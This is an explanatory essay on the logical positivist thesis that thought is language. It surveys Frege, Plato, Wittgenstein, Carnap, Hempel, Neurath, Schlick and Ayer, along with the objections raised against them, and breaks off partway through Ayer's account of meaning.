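# Whether thought and language are the same thing: the logical positivist thesis and the case against it

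## What it would mean for thought and language to be the same

Philosophers disagree about whether thinking is anything more than using language. Some hold that to think is to talk, aloud or silently, or to use other symbols. Several logical positivists, who belonged to a movement of philosophers and scientists active in Vienna and elsewhere between the two world wars, held this view. Their critics answer that people think things they never say, and sometimes things they have no words for. In his *Introduction* to a collection of essays on thought and language, Preston uses the name "lingualism" for the wider tradition that places all thought "in" language, and begins its history with Plato.

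An everyday case illustrates much of what the two sides argue over. A woman meets a friend who is wearing a new coat. She thinks the coat is ugly and makes her friend look worse, but she says, "It suits you." Something about the way it hangs from the shoulders also bothers her, and she could not put it into words.

The woman's thought that the coat is ugly is private because she could say it but doesn't. Her thought that the coat does not suit her friend is divergent because what she tells the friend contradicts it. Her impression of the shoulders is partial because she can put only a little of it into words ("it's how it hangs"). These labels can overlap. The thought that the coat does not suit the friend is also private until the woman tells her husband about it that evening. It is still divergent after that, because her remark to the friend still contradicts it.

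### Thoughts, thinking and assertion

The word "thought" can mean either what someone thinks or an episode of thinking it. Suppose the friend's mother also thinks the coat is ugly. Then there is one thought, that the coat is ugly, and there are two episodes of thinking it, the woman's on a street corner and the mother's over breakfast. Only the thought is true or false, and only the episodes have dates and durations. Here "thought" means what someone thinks, and "thinking" means the episode or activity of having it, weighing it or working it out.

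The German logician Gottlob Frege built much of his philosophy on this distinction. Frege (1918), in *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought"), used "thought" for anything about which we can ask whether it is true. He argued that a thought cannot belong to one person's mind as a pain does. If it did, people could speak only of "my Pythagorean theorem" and "yours", and the two could never conflict. People arguing about the theorem's truth would be like two men arguing about whether a hundred-mark note is genuine, each meaning the note in his own pocket. Frege concluded that thoughts are neither physical things nor contents of consciousness, and assigned them to a "third realm". Rousse (2015), in *Demythologizing the Third Realm*, argues that this phrase need not commit Frege to a separate region of reality. On his reading, it marks the difference between asserting something, which others can contradict,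 and venting a feeling, which they can't.

We can use the distinction without settling that dispute, and it removes a possible confusion about privacy. The woman's thought about the coat is private only in that she keeps it to herself. Anyone else can have the same thought, and the mother does.

Frege also distinguished grasping a thought, which he called thinking, from recognising it as true (judging) and making that judgement known (asserting). Künne (2013), in *Merely entertaining a thought, judging and asserting*, uses "merely entertaining" for grasping a thought without going further. Frege's main evidence was the yes-or-no question. "Is the coat ugly?" contains the same thought as "The coat is ugly", and someone who asks it has grasped the thought without yet taking it to be true. He observed that researchers routinely frame a thought they could put as a question, investigate it, and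 only then recognise it as true. Frege wrote that "We can think without making a judgement" in an unpublished fragment of 1897, which appears in English in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*.

So the woman grasps the thought that the coat is ugly and judges it true, but doesn't assert it. When she says "It suits you", she asserts a thought that she judges false. Frege's wording fits that second case badly. If to assert is to make a judgement known, then liars don't assert, because they have no such judgement to make known. It is better to say that someone asserts a thought when she says it in a way that presents it as true, whether or not she believes it.

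Even with that definition, the form of a sentence does not settle whether its speaker has asserted anything. Frege wrote that an actor who speaks a line he knows to be false neither asserts nor lies, just as stage thunder is not thunder. For the same reason, "It suits you", said by reflex to a friend in a new coat, may not be an assertion. If both women take it as a ritual noise, the speaker has asserted nothing that could differ from what she thinks.

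A person can judge something to be true without telling anyone. *Frege on Judgement and the Judging Agent* (van der Schaar, 2018) quotes a draft letter in which Frege called judging "certainly an inner mental process", while insisting that the truth of what one judges does not depend on who judges it. Whether this inner process needs words is a separate question, to which Plato gave a much older answer.

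### The soul's talk with itself

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, which Preston takes as the starting point of lingualism, Socrates describes thinking as "a talk which the soul has with itself". The soul asks itself questions and answers them, affirming and denying. When it settles on an answer, it has formed an opinion, which Socrates treats as a statement made silently to oneself. This is close to what Frege would call a judgement, except that Socrates takes it to be a piece of speech.

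Socrates then asks whether anybody, sane or mad, has ever seriously told himself that an ox must be a horse, or that odd numbers are even. Theaetetus agrees that nobody has. But if having an opinion is telling oneself something, as Socrates has described it, then nobody has ever held such an opinion, and false opinion cannot consist in taking one thing for another. This leaves Socrates with no account of false opinion. In Plato's *Sophist* (Harold Fowler's translation of 1921), a visitor uses the same description to argue that opinions can be false, because speech can be false, thought is the soul's conversation with itself, and opinion is where that conversation ends.

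*Plato and the "Internal Dialogue"* warns modern readers against finding in these passages either a universal language of thought or the kind of private inner space that later Christian and modern writers described. It interprets the inner dialogue as more like an exchange within a small community of voices. If that is right, the soul as Plato describes it is less isolated than the woman with her opinion of the coat.

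Frege wrote that a thought clothes itself in a sentence and so becomes easier to grasp, which implies that the thought and the sentence are distinct. Preston still counts him as a lingualist because Frege explained thinking as a relation to the senses of sentences. Preston also includes in this tradition the psychologist John B. Watson, who in 1919 identified thoughts with "the action of language mechanisms". B. F. Skinner is loosely connected to it, though he denied that thinking is talking under one's breath and linked it to the probability of verbal behaviour. Because these views differ, an argument that refutes Watson may not refute Frege.

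### How one difference refutes an identity

In both arguments, Plato infers that opinion has a property because speech has it. This inference is justified by what philosophers now call Leibniz's law, or the indiscernibility of identicals: if *a* and *b* are the same thing, then whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*. The law also gives critics their best way to argue that thought and language are different, because if some episode of thinking has a property that no use of language has, then thinking is not simply the use of language.

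Similarities between thought and language do not prove that they are the same thing. Preston lists the parallels that lingualists rely on. The thought that the ice is thin and the sentence "The ice is thin" have the same meaning and are true or false together, and the complexity of what people can think seems to match the complexity of what they can say. Identity would explain these parallels well, but so would the hypothesis that people have shaped their sentences to fit their thoughts.

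The rule is also easy to misuse. The property must belong to the thinking itself, not to someone's beliefs about it. Frege's example of Venus shows why. The thought that the Evening Star is itself differs from the thought that it is the Morning Star, and someone can accept the first while doubting the second, even though both names refer to one planet. Similarly, a woman who is certain that she is thinking but unsure whether she is using words has not yet found a difference between thinking and using words. A critic who argues that thinking "doesn't feel like talking" must also give some reason to trust that feeling.

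Another misuse is to compare a thought with an episode of speech. Frege had good reasons to deny that thoughts are sentences. A speaker can replace "horse" with "steed" or "nag", or turn an active sentence into a passive one, and express the same thought. A sentence can also convey more than the thought it expresses. For example, "Alfred has still not come" hints that someone expects Alfred, but it is not false just because nobody does. These reasons concern what is thought rather than the act of thinking, so someone could accept them all and still maintain that each episode of thinking is an episode of using some sentence.

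### Four claims

The slogan that thought is language can stand for at least four claims, and a different sort of case would refute each of them.

| Claim | What it amounts to | A case that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity thesis | Every episode of thinking is an episode of using language or other symbols, and nothing further | Someone thinks something definite while using no words, images or other symbols |
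| Logical behaviourism | Statements about what people think mean the same as statements about what they say and do, or would say and do | Two people think differently, though they would speak and act alike in every possible circumstance |
| Coextension thesis | Whatever someone can think, someone can say, and the reverse | A thought that no sentence of any possible language could state, or a meaningful sentence whose content nobody could think |
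| Dependence thesis | Only a creature with a language can have thoughts | An infant, an animal or a person without any language has a thought |

The identity thesis does not require that all talk be thinking. A parrot's "good morning" is no objection to it.

The woman's private thought does not refute any of the four. A defender of the identity thesis will reply that she said "ugly" to herself, as Plato's soul would have done. A logical behaviourist will point to what she would say if her friend asked for the honest truth. She can have that tendency without ever showing it, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. A thought that made no difference to what she would say or do under any conditions would be a counterexample, but it is hard to see how anyone could exhibit one, since she would have to say or do something to make it known. The fact that her thought differs from what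 she says is no better an objection. It shows that thinking something is not the same as asserting it, but a person can say one thing aloud and another silently.

The partial impression is a more promising counterexample, but it is harder to assess. Words ordinarily fall short of thoughts in some ways. Frege noted that the wording of a sentence with "today", "here" or "I" does not by itself fix which thought the speaker expresses; the hearer also needs to know who spoke and when, and perhaps where the speaker was pointing. If the woman can point at a seam and say "it's that", her expression is complete enough. Or the right word may exist, but she can't recall it. The coextension thesis allows both cases, but it rules out an impression that nobody could ever put into words. The critic must first show that the impression is a thought at all. If it is only a feeling of unease about the shoulders,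 it is neither true nor false, so there is nothing for a sentence to state.

One of the stronger candidates for an unsayable thought comes from Frege. He held that everyone is presented to himself in a special way in which he is presented to nobody else. When a certain Dr Lauben thinks that he has been wounded, he probably thinks of himself in that way, and then only he can grasp the thought. He can't communicate it, because when he tells others "I have been wounded", he has to use "I" in a sense they can grasp, something like "the person now speaking to you", and that expresses a different thought. This is hard to reconcile with Rousse's view that Fregean thoughts are essentially communicable. The example refutes the coextension thesis if saying a thought means telling it to someone else, but not if Lauben can say it to himself, using "I" in his own special sense.

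### Identity without dependence, and the reverse

The identity thesis can be false while the dependence thesis is true, just as castling in chess depends on having learned the rules but is not a way of reciting them. Suppose the woman looks at the coat and thinks, without using any word, image or other symbol, that it won't last the winter. This would refute the identity thesis, but it would not show that a creature without language could have had the same thought. The woman has spoken English all her life, and her ability to think about next winter may depend on it.

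Some philosophers have held that thought requires language without holding that the two are the same. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1982 that only creatures with language have beliefs, but, as Preston observes, he did not equate thought with language. Frege arguably held a similar view, at least about human beings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* attributes to him the view that language is indispensable for thought, although he spent much of his career fighting the ways language distorts it. Rousse also reads him as holding that people grasp thoughts through their capacity to use language. Neither reading treats the thoughts themselves as sentences.

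The identity thesis could also be true while the dependence thesis is false. Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, proposed that people think in an inborn mental code distinct from English or any other language they speak. If infants and animals have such a code, they can think without an ordinary language, but all their thinking still consists of using symbols. A chimpanzee that plans its route to a fruit tree would then count against the dependence thesis. To use the same case against the identity thesis, someone would have to show that the chimpanzee plans without inner symbols.

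## The Vienna Circle on statements about thoughts

The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested before Fodor that people think in symbols other than those of the languages they speak. He wrote in a notebook in 1916 that thinking "is a kind of language", because a thought, like a sentence, is a logical picture of how things might be. The notebook was not published until 1961. The members of the Vienna Circle, who began meeting around the philosopher Moritz Schlick in the early 1920s, knew the idea from the book Wittgenstein based on such notes, the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921).

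### Thoughts in the *Tractatus*

Wittgenstein held that a sentence represents a situation by sharing its structure, much as toy cars on a table can represent a road accident. He called a thought "a logical picture of facts" and also "a proposition with a sense", meaning roughly a sentence used to say that something is so. Although this seems to turn thoughts into sentences, he answered "No!" when Bertrand Russell asked him whether thoughts consist of words. He wrote that they consist of psychical constituents that relate to reality as words do, and he left it to psychologists to find out what these constituents are.

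In *Thoughts of the Tractatus*, Aalto describes two ways of fitting these remarks together. Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher who had studied with Wittgenstein, took the letter to mean that every thought is made of mental elements, and that a speaker gives a sentence its meaning by thinking the thought's sense into it. A true statement then involves three matching structures: the situation, the thought and the sentence. Aalto objects that adding the thought explains nothing, because if mental elements represent things as words do, how they represent is just as puzzling. On Aalto's own reading, an unexpressed thought has mental constituents, but once someone expresses it, the thought is simply the sentence in use.

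The dispute depends partly on punctuation. In English, Wittgenstein calls a thought a propositional sign "applied and thought out", as if thinking were a further step after applying it. The commas in the German allow "thought" to be read as another word for "applied". Both readings are compatible with the identity thesis, which allows for symbols other than words. The letter to Russell does count against the narrower view that thinking is always silent speech in German or English.

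The *Tractatus* is much more clearly committed to the coextension thesis. Wittgenstein wrote that we cannot say what we cannot think, and he told Russell that what language can express "comes to the same" as what can be thought. He believed that some things can only be shown, such as the structure that a sentence shares with the situation it pictures. But he held that nobody can think these things either, so they are not unsayable thoughts.

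Another of Wittgenstein's remarks seems to support the other side. Frege had said that a thought clothes itself in a sentence. Wittgenstein added that the clothes are a disguise, and that nobody can infer the shape of the body from them. Aalto takes this to be about grammar. A word like "bank" has two different meanings, and the surface of a sentence may hide how its parts fit together, but someone could in principle rewrite the sentence to make its logical form plain. If Aalto is right, better language would reveal the thought that the original sentence disguised.

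### The verification principle

The Circle credited Wittgenstein with a test for whether a sentence states anything. Passmore's encyclopedia article *Logical Positivism* (1967) gives the early version, that the meaning of a proposition is identical with the method of verifying it. The Circle's members used the test against sentences such as "The Absolute is beyond time". They concluded that this sentence is empty rather than false, because no possible experience would bear it out, and that its denial is equally empty. They exempted logic and mathematics, which they thought true only because they convey no facts.

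Rudolf Carnap, a German philosopher who had joined the Circle in 1926, applied the principle to minds in his paper "Psychology in Physical Language" (1932–33). An English translation appears in Ayer's anthology *Logical Positivism* (1959). Its editor, the English philosopher A. J. Ayer, had attended the Circle's meetings in 1933 and later argued that thinking is the use of symbols. Carnap's reasoning, applied to thoughts, goes like this:

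1. A factual statement has content only if we can deduce from it some observations that would test it.
2. If the same observations follow from two statements, then they have the same content.
3. All that I could observe of another person's thinking is that person's body: speech, conduct and, with instruments, processes under the skin.
4. So a statement about what another person is thinking has no content, for me, beyond what it implies about that person's body.
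5. If a supposed thought would make no difference to anything I could observe, then a sentence that ascribes it to someone has no content for me.

The woman's private thought about the coat passes this test, since she would reveal it if her husband asked. The principle excludes only a thought that she would not reveal under any circumstances and that would leave no trace in her brain. Even then, "She has such a thought" and "She has no such thought" would be equally meaningless, so the principle would not show that she lacks one.

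The doubtful step is restricting me to what I can observe of her body. The woman may say that she knows what she is thinking and so can verify it herself. Carnap replied that if her report referred to something non-physical, only she could test it, and it would therefore mean something only to her. He concluded that science could not use it. That may be so, but the conclusion depends not only on the verification principle but also on the assumption that a factual statement must be testable by more than one person. If a test by the thinker alone were enough, a completely hidden thought could still be the subject of a factual statement.

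No one could verify the verification principle by observation, so by its own standard it seems to have no factual meaning. Passmore explains that the positivists came to treat it as a proposal about which sentences to count as meaningful. A philosopher who believes in unobservable thoughts can then reject the proposal.

### The excited man and the firm support

Otto Neurath, an economist and member of the Circle, coined the word "physicalism". Symons (2024), in *Neurath's Physicalism*, relates the doctrine to Neurath's socialism. Neurath wanted people to decide together how to organise science and industry, and he thought this required a common language for talking about physical things. Carnap took up the logical side of the project, trying to show that every sentence of psychology can be translated into the language of physics.

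He used "translation" in a different sense from a dictionary's, counting two sentences as translations of each other if we can deduce each from the other by rules valid at all times and places. Any observation that confirms one then also confirms the other.

Carnap set out his main example in two columns, one for the statement "This wooden support is very firm" and the other for "Mr A is now excited." I might conclude from the support's shape and colour that it is firm, because supports that look like that usually turn out to be firm. I might conclude from Mr A's face and handwriting that he is excited, because people who look and write like that usually turn out to be excited. I could be wrong in either case. So "Mr A is excited" can't just mean that his face has a certain expression, and Carnap asked what else it means.

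His answer for the support was that it has an inner structure which keeps it from bending noticeably under a light load, though it will bend or break under a heavier one. His answer for Mr A was a state of Mr A's body, especially his central nervous system. Mr A's pulse and breathing are fast. If someone questions him, he will give vehement and factually unsatisfactory answers, and certain other stimuli will make him move about in agitation.

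Physicists would accept this account of the support. If someone told them that the wood also contained a force called firmness, which always accompanied the structure but could not be detected separately, they would think it a myth. Carnap thought most psychologists of his day believed the same kind of myth about excitement.

One objection is that people know what it is like to be excited but not what it is like to be a wooden support. When I am angry, I feel anger as well as having a red face, so when I see your red face I can infer that you feel anger too. Carnap compared this to finding matches in one box and inferring that a similar box also contains matches. He accepted the inference about the second box because I can open it and check. But he thought that nothing could count as checking another person for a non-physical feeling. His reply depends on the verification principle, since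 without it an inference can be reasonable even if nobody could ever check the conclusion.

Carnap also thought that asking the person would not help. We have to understand someone's statement that he was angry before we can believe it. Carnap imagined bright patterns in the sky that spelled out a sentence. A meaningless sentence would not gain meaning by appearing there, he said, and a sentence that we can't test does not gain meaning when someone says it. He treated people's reports about themselves as evidence of their physical state, much like voltmeter readings, though usually more informative.

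He gave the same analysis of statements about one's own mind. A tired child says, "Now I am happy to be in bed." The child learned to say this from his mother, who said it of him on similar occasions and could judge only by what she saw of his body. Wittgenstein later developed a related idea into his argument that there can be no private language.

None of this amounts to the claim that thinking is speaking. Carnap denied that "A now sees red" and "A now says 'I see red'" have the same content. The first ascribes to A a physical state that would lead him to say "I see red" under certain circumstances. Carnap also agreed that people have experiences they don't report. If we treat thoughts the same way, the woman can be in the bodily state of thinking the coat ugly without saying "ugly" even to herself.

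That extension needs more support than Carnap gave it. Unlike excitement or seeing red, the thought that the coat is ugly is true or false. A translation of "She thinks that the coat is ugly" has to distinguish the state of thinking this from the state of thinking that the coat is expensive, and his analysis of Mr A provides no way to do so.

### Paul's toothache

Carl Hempel belonged to the Berlin group, which worked closely with the Circle. He published his own analysis in French in 1935, and Wilfrid Sellars's English translation dates from 1949, according to Philosophie.ch's *Carl Gustav Hempel*. Hempel asked what would verify the statement that Paul has a toothache. He listed several conditions: Paul weeps and holds his jaw, he says when asked what is wrong that his tooth hurts, a dentist finds a decayed tooth, Paul's blood pressure and digestion change, and certain processes occur in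 his central nervous system. Hempel did not consider the list complete, but he thought the statement about the toothache abbreviated the statements on such a list.

Textbooks usually class Carnap and Hempel as logical behaviourists. Crawford, in *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory*, argues that this misdescribes them. Logical behaviourism is supposed to be a claim about meanings, which a competent speaker could check by reflection, as she can check that bachelors are unmarried. But nobody could work out by reflection what a toothache does to Paul's blood pressure, and Hempel must have known that this connection is empirical. Crawford concludes that Carnap and Hempel used "translation" for equivalences that scientists would have to discover.

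The texts support Crawford on this point. Both men counted events in the nervous system among the things a psychological statement describes, so neither held that statements about minds are only about actual and possible behaviour. This makes their claim harder to refute but less interesting as a claim about meaning, because people understood "He has a toothache" long before they knew anything about nerves.

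Carnap replied that even without physiology we can describe Mr A's state indirectly, as the state that produces certain behaviour and makes a certain impression on onlookers. In the same way, people used "warm" for a physical property before they could measure it. This explains how people who know no physiology can talk about a state of the nervous system. But they then have to identify the state by its effects on what a person says and does, which causes trouble when the state is a belief.

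### Neurath's speaking thinkers

Neurath came closer than Carnap or Hempel to treating thinking as a form of speech. In "Sociology and Physicalism", also in *Logical Positivism*, he analysed what happens when someone perceives a screeching saw cutting through a blue wooden cube. He said that changes occur in the perception area of the brain and perhaps in the speech area. He identified changes in the speech area with what behaviourists such as Watson called "speech-thought", and thought it unimportant whether they involve the larynx. He later wrote that he and those who agreed with him always confined themselves "to the sphere of linguistic thought".

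Neurath also treated thinking as silent speech in "Protocol Sentences" (1932–33), his reply to Carnap on how scientists should record observations. He gave this example of a complete record: Otto's protocol at 3:17 is that at 3:16 Otto said to himself that at 3:15 there was a table in the room, perceived by Otto. "Said to himself" is the English translation of the German *Sprechdenken*, literally "speech-thinking". The record has no separate entry for what Otto thought apart from what he silently said.

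Neurath gave no argument that all thinking is speaking. He believed that we can compare statements only with other statements, and that it makes no sense to step outside language and compare it with "experience" or "the world". Someone who believes this will leave the phrase "wordless thought" out of the scientific vocabulary without first investigating whether such thoughts exist. Neurath's term "speech-thinking" is therefore better evidence of how he wanted scientists to talk than of any discovery about thinking.

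Hans Hahn, the Circle's mathematician, made a comparable claim about reasoning. In a lecture that Ayer also reprinted, he wrote that we learn nothing new about the world by thinking, which can only transform what has already been said. This ties reasoning to statements but leaves open whether someone could reason without putting the statements into words.

Neurath had no difficulty explaining how people can think one thing and assert another. In his example, Otto says to himself that there is nothing in the room but a bird, and then writes, to amuse himself, that there is nothing in it but a table. Neurath treated the thought and the written statement as two physical events involving two sentences.

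He was also prepared to overrule what people report about themselves. Carnap held that a person's basic observation reports need no verification. To show that they do, Neurath invented a scholar, Kalon, who can write with both hands at once. Kalon writes with his left hand that he perceived only a table in the room, and with his right that he perceived only a bird. At least one of the reports must be rejected. Neurath would decide which by checking how well each fits with everything else scientists accept, and he said that he might discard one of his own reports in favour of one of Kalon's. On his view, then, the woman's own report does not settle what she thought about the coat.

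### Schlick on what language leaves out

In lectures he gave in London in 1932, later published as *Form and Content*, Schlick argued that people can communicate the structure of their experience but never its content. Two people can agree that grass is the colour of leaves, that it differs in colour from the sky, and that orange lies between red and yellow. If the colours one of them experiences are quite different from the other's but are related to one another in the same ways, the two will still agree about every colour they discuss. The quality each experiences therefore plays no part in what they tell each other.

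Wittgenstein ended the *Tractatus* with the remark that whereof one cannot speak, thereof one must be silent. Neurath also wanted philosophers to be silent, but he complained that the remark sounds as though there were something to be silent about.

Schlick's view still doesn't count against the coextension thesis. Someone's experience of green is neither true nor false, so it isn't a thought. The statement "Her green is like mine" has no content by Schlick's standards if nothing could test it. The woman's unease about the shoulders of the coat isn't a thought either, if it is only a feeling.

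Schlick's account of meaning is harder to reconcile with the idea that thinking is only the use of symbols. Passmore reports that Schlick thought explanations of meaning end in a silent act of pointing, because we can't keep defining words by other words. The person who follows the pointing has to notice something, such as a colour, and noticing a colour is not obviously a use of symbols. Few other members of the Circle accepted this account.

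### Pretence

Of these writers, only Wittgenstein stated outright that thinking is a kind of language, in a notebook that the Circle hadn't seen. Neurath wrote as if it were true. Carnap and Hempel claimed only that statements about minds can be translated into physical ones, so a wordless thought would not count against their view if it made some difference to the body. Their critics instead needed a case in which what a person does doesn't match what goes on in that person's mind.

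Hempel had anticipated the simplest objection, that people can pretend. Somebody who fakes a toothache may groan convincingly, but a dentist will find nothing wrong with his teeth, and his nervous system will not be in the state of someone with a real toothache. Hempel thought it would be a contradiction to say that somebody who passed every test, including those on his nervous system, was only pretending.

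The American philosopher Hilary Putnam looked at the opposite case in "Brains and Behaviour" (1963). He imagined a community of "super-spartans", who have trained themselves never to wince or cry out but will calmly admit to being in pain if asked. He then imagined people who also suppress all talk of pain. They claim not to know what the word means, and after many generations their children are born with the same restraint. Putnam maintained that these people could still be in pain. If he was right, no statement about their behaviour means the same as the statement that they are in pain.

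A behaviourist can reply that people who hide their pain still have a tendency to groan, which would show if they stopped wanting to hide it. But then the supposed translation is about what they want as well as what they do, and "want" is another psychological word.

Putnam's example does much less damage to Carnap and Hempel. Putnam allowed that a scientist might detect the pain from what was happening in these people's brains, and both Carnap and Hempel had included the nervous system in their translations. Crawford points out that Putnam cited no work by any logical positivist. Putnam was arguing against a weaker doctrine about behaviour, because he considered the Circle's version too extreme to be worth refuting.

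### Belief with desire

Roderick Chisholm in the United States and Peter Geach in England each published a more serious objection in 1957. A belief leads to particular behaviour only in combination with what the person wants and what else they believe.

We might try to translate "Tom believes that the ice is thin" as "Tom will keep off the ice". But Tom will walk onto it if he wants to fall in, so we add the condition "if he wants to stay dry". Now we have to translate "wants" too. Perhaps wanting to stay dry is a tendency to do whatever will keep one dry. But Tom does what he *believes* will keep him dry, and he may be mistaken. The translation therefore still needs the word "believes", which we were trying to eliminate, and translating it again in the same way will reintroduce it.

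Geach's example was Samuel Johnson, who once did penance by standing bareheaded in the rain in Uttoxeter marketplace. Suppose Johnson got there early and stood waiting for a shower he expected. Most people who expect rain look for shelter, so nobody could have told from his behaviour that he thought it was about to rain without knowing that he wanted to get wet.

Carnap could have said that the belief is whatever state of Tom's nervous system keeps him off the ice. But until physiologists find that state, Carnap would have to identify it by its effects, and it has those effects only in combination with Tom's desires and his other beliefs. The example of excitement makes this look easier than it is, because excited people tend to speed up no matter what they want.

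Later philosophers tried to avoid the circularity by defining beliefs and desires together, through the whole pattern of their causes and effects. This may well work, but it means accepting Chisholm and Geach's main point, because a statement about a single belief then has no behavioural translation of its own.

### How Carnap and Hempel gave up translation

Carnap had abandoned full translation some twenty years before Chisholm and Geach published their objection, partly for a reason unrelated to minds. As Passmore explains, the verification principle made scientific laws meaningless, because no set of observations is equivalent to a law about every piece of metal or every planet. Carnap noticed the same problem with ordinary statements, since no set of experiences guarantees that there is a table in the room. He and most of the others therefore settled for confirmation, on which a statement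 is meaningful if observations can count for or against it. If no set of observations exhausts what we mean by "There is a table in the room", there is no reason to expect one to exhaust what we mean by "She is angry".

In 1936 Carnap introduced reduction sentences. A definition of "angry" would specify exactly what has to be true of an angry person in every situation, but a reduction sentence covers only one kind of situation. An example is "If someone insults a person, then that person is angry if and only if he shouts." This does not settle whether a person whom nobody has insulted is angry. Further reduction sentences for other situations can each fix the meaning of "angry" a little more, but they need never amount to a definition.

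Carnap knew that even this example is too simple. Crawford quotes a 1938 paper in which Carnap wrote that "angry" can't yet be defined by behaviour, because a person with strong self-control might suppress every outward sign. He compared anger to an electric charge. A charged body attracts other bodies, but the charge is distinct from that attraction, just as anger is distinct from an angry person's movements. Carnap had thus accepted the objection from concealment long before Putnam used imaginary spartans to make it.

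He went further in remarks he added to his old paper for *Logical Positivism*. He still thought that treating excitement as a tendency to behave in certain ways might be adequate for everyday talk. In scientific psychology, he now preferred to treat words like "excitement" as theoretical terms, which get their meaning from the theory that contains them and from rules that connect parts of the theory with observation. He continued to hold that psychological statements are about the person's physical state, but he no longer demanded that every psychological term be defined by things we can observe.

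Hempel changed his mind in much the same way. In a 1977 note for a reprint of the toothache paper, he wrote that he had already dropped the translation thesis by the time Sellars's English version came out. For a while he thought that sets of behavioural tendencies partly characterise psychological states without defining them. In the early 1960s he also accepted that we can't infer a person's beliefs from their actions without assuming something about their aims, or infer their aims without assuming something about their beliefs. By 1977 he thought that psychologists introduce words for mental states the way physicists introduce the terms of a theory.

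## Ayer's argument that thinking is the use of symbols

Neurath wrote as if thinking were a form of speech, but he gave no argument for this. A. J. Ayer gave one in his inaugural lecture at University College London, published as *Thinking and Meaning* (Ayer 1947). He argued that someone who uses symbols intelligently is already thinking, and that no separate mental process has to accompany the symbols. This is probably the most direct statement of the identity thesis by anyone close to the Vienna Circle.

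Ayer dedicated the lecture to Gilbert Ryle, who had taught him at Oxford and suggested that he go to Vienna. In his British Academy memoir *Alfred Jules Ayer*, Quinton (1997) calls the lecture bold and finds Ryle's influence throughout.

### Removing the mind, the process and the object

Suppose Tom is standing beside a frozen pond and wondering whether the ice is thin. The theory that Ayer set out to reduce divides an episode like this into five parts:

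1. the person who thinks, Tom;
2. the instrument he thinks with, his mind;
3. the process of exercising that instrument, which the theory treats as a series of mental acts of wondering, believing, doubting and so on;
4. the medium, which is the words or images that go through his head;
5. the object of his thinking, which is what the words mean.

Ayer started with the mind, the supposed instrument of thinking, and left the person who thinks unanalyzed. "I think that we can dispense with the mind," he told his audience. Tom sees the pond with his eyes, but he has no comparable instrument for thinking. To say that he has a mind is only to say that mental events occur in his life. Quinton points out that Ayer's principles would also have let him analyze Tom into those mental events and the actual and possible sense-experiences that make up a body. But the identity thesis concerns what Tom's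 thinking consists of, and the answer could be the same whatever Tom is.

Ayer's denial that thinking is a separate process matters much more. On the theory he was attacking, Tom silently says "Will it hold?" and also performs a mental act of wondering, which the words merely accompany. Ayer denied that introspection reveals any such act. Tom may notice the words, a mental picture of dark ice and perhaps a flutter in his stomach, but no separate act of wondering. Ayer concluded that the thinking is the use of the words and pictures, so long as Tom uses them intelligently. Tom's failure to notice a further act is weak evidence on its own, since he might miss one that was very quick or that he didn't know how to look for.

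Ayer's symbols include images as well as words, so his thesis is wider than the claim that people think in English or some other natural language. On his view, someone who adds by picturing beads on an abacus is thinking just as much as someone who mutters numerals. To refute Ayer, a critic therefore has to find an episode of thinking that involves no words and no images used as symbols.

That leaves the object. Philosophers have often said that a word like "ice" has meaning because it stands for a concept or a universal (a feature that many things can share), and that a sentence has meaning because it expresses a proposition, which is roughly what Frege called a thought. Ayer considered these explanations empty. If we say that "The ice is thin" has meaning because it expresses the proposition that the ice is thin, we have said only that it means what it means.

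Frege believed in such objects, though, because two people can have the same thought or contradict each other. Ayer can say that they use sentences with the same or conflicting meanings. He then has to explain what makes two sentences have the same meaning without saying that they express the same proposition.

### Adding with and without thinking

A parrot can say "The ice is thin", so producing symbols is not enough for thinking. Ayer's thesis therefore depends on what it is to use symbols intelligently. He held that people who think what they are doing are doing one thing, not acting and thinking separately, and that they do it with certain dispositions, such as a readiness to correct or adjust it as they go along.

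Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, developed this account in full and argued for it without relying on introspection. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if intelligent thinking comes before it. That thinking can also be done well or badly, so to be intelligent it would need more intelligent thinking before it, and so on without end, which means nobody could ever begin. Some acts must therefore be intelligent because of the way people perform them. Jackson (2019), in *Gilbert Ryle's adverbialism*, interprets Ryle as holding that an action is bodily behaviour in a certain mode, style or manner. Walking slowly is a useful comparison because it involves no second activity besides walking.

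For example, a cashier adds 47, 38 and 26 aloud. She says, "Seven and eight, fifteen, and six, twenty-one. One, carry two," and then, "Four and three, seven, and two, nine, and two, eleven." Her total is 111. If the last number had been 29, she would have said "twenty-four" instead of "twenty-one" and reached 114. If she had said "sixteen" by mistake, she would probably have noticed. She could also explain that the two she carried stood for two tens. On Ayer's account, her thinking is her saying these words while ready to adjust to different numbers, notice mistakes and explain her steps, and she need not also be calculating silently.

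She then adds the same figures silently. The numerals now go through her head, but she is just as ready to correct a slip or to respond to a different figure. Ayer can say the same about this case as about the first.

A boy has learned the cashier's words by heart and recites them, with the figures in front of him, while thinking about cricket. He sounds exactly like her, but if someone changes the 26 to 29, he will still say "twenty-one". Ryle drew a general contrast of this kind between intelligent capacities and habits.

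The cashier does part of her sum by rote too. She learned at school that seven and eight make fifteen, and she doesn't work it out again. Her performance is intelligent because of how she conducts the whole sum. The difference between her and the boy has to be that she is ready to correct herself at this moment and he isn't. It can't simply be that she has an ability he lacks, because he may be able to add well when he pays attention.

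Ayer and Ryle differed over the cashier's silent sum. Ryle wrote that to speak of a person's mind is not to speak of "a second theatre of special-status incidents", a passage Ayer (1970) quoted in an essay on Ryle. The strongest doctrine Ayer found in Ryle was logical behaviourism, but the argument in Ayer's own lecture does not require it. Quinton notes that Ayer had no objection to private events, so Ayer could accept that numerals really pass through the cashier's head, where nobody else can observe them.

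### Connecting symbols with the world

The boy's recitation and the cashier's sum consist of the same words, but Ayer held that only someone who uses symbols meaningfully is thinking, so he had to explain what makes their use meaningful. He couldn't say that the cashier thinks the meaning of "seven" while she says it, because explaining thinking by the use of symbols would then be circular. He had also already rejected the explanation that "seven" stands for an abstract object.

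Ayer first suggested that we say what a symbol means by interpreting it in terms of other symbols, as a dictionary does. But someone who knew no Finnish could look up word after word in a Finnish dictionary and never learn what any of them meant. Ayer therefore added that symbols which describe things must in the end be related to "actual situations". "Ice" would mean what it does partly because of how people use it when ice is in front of them. Schlick had similarly said that explanations of meaning end in pointing.

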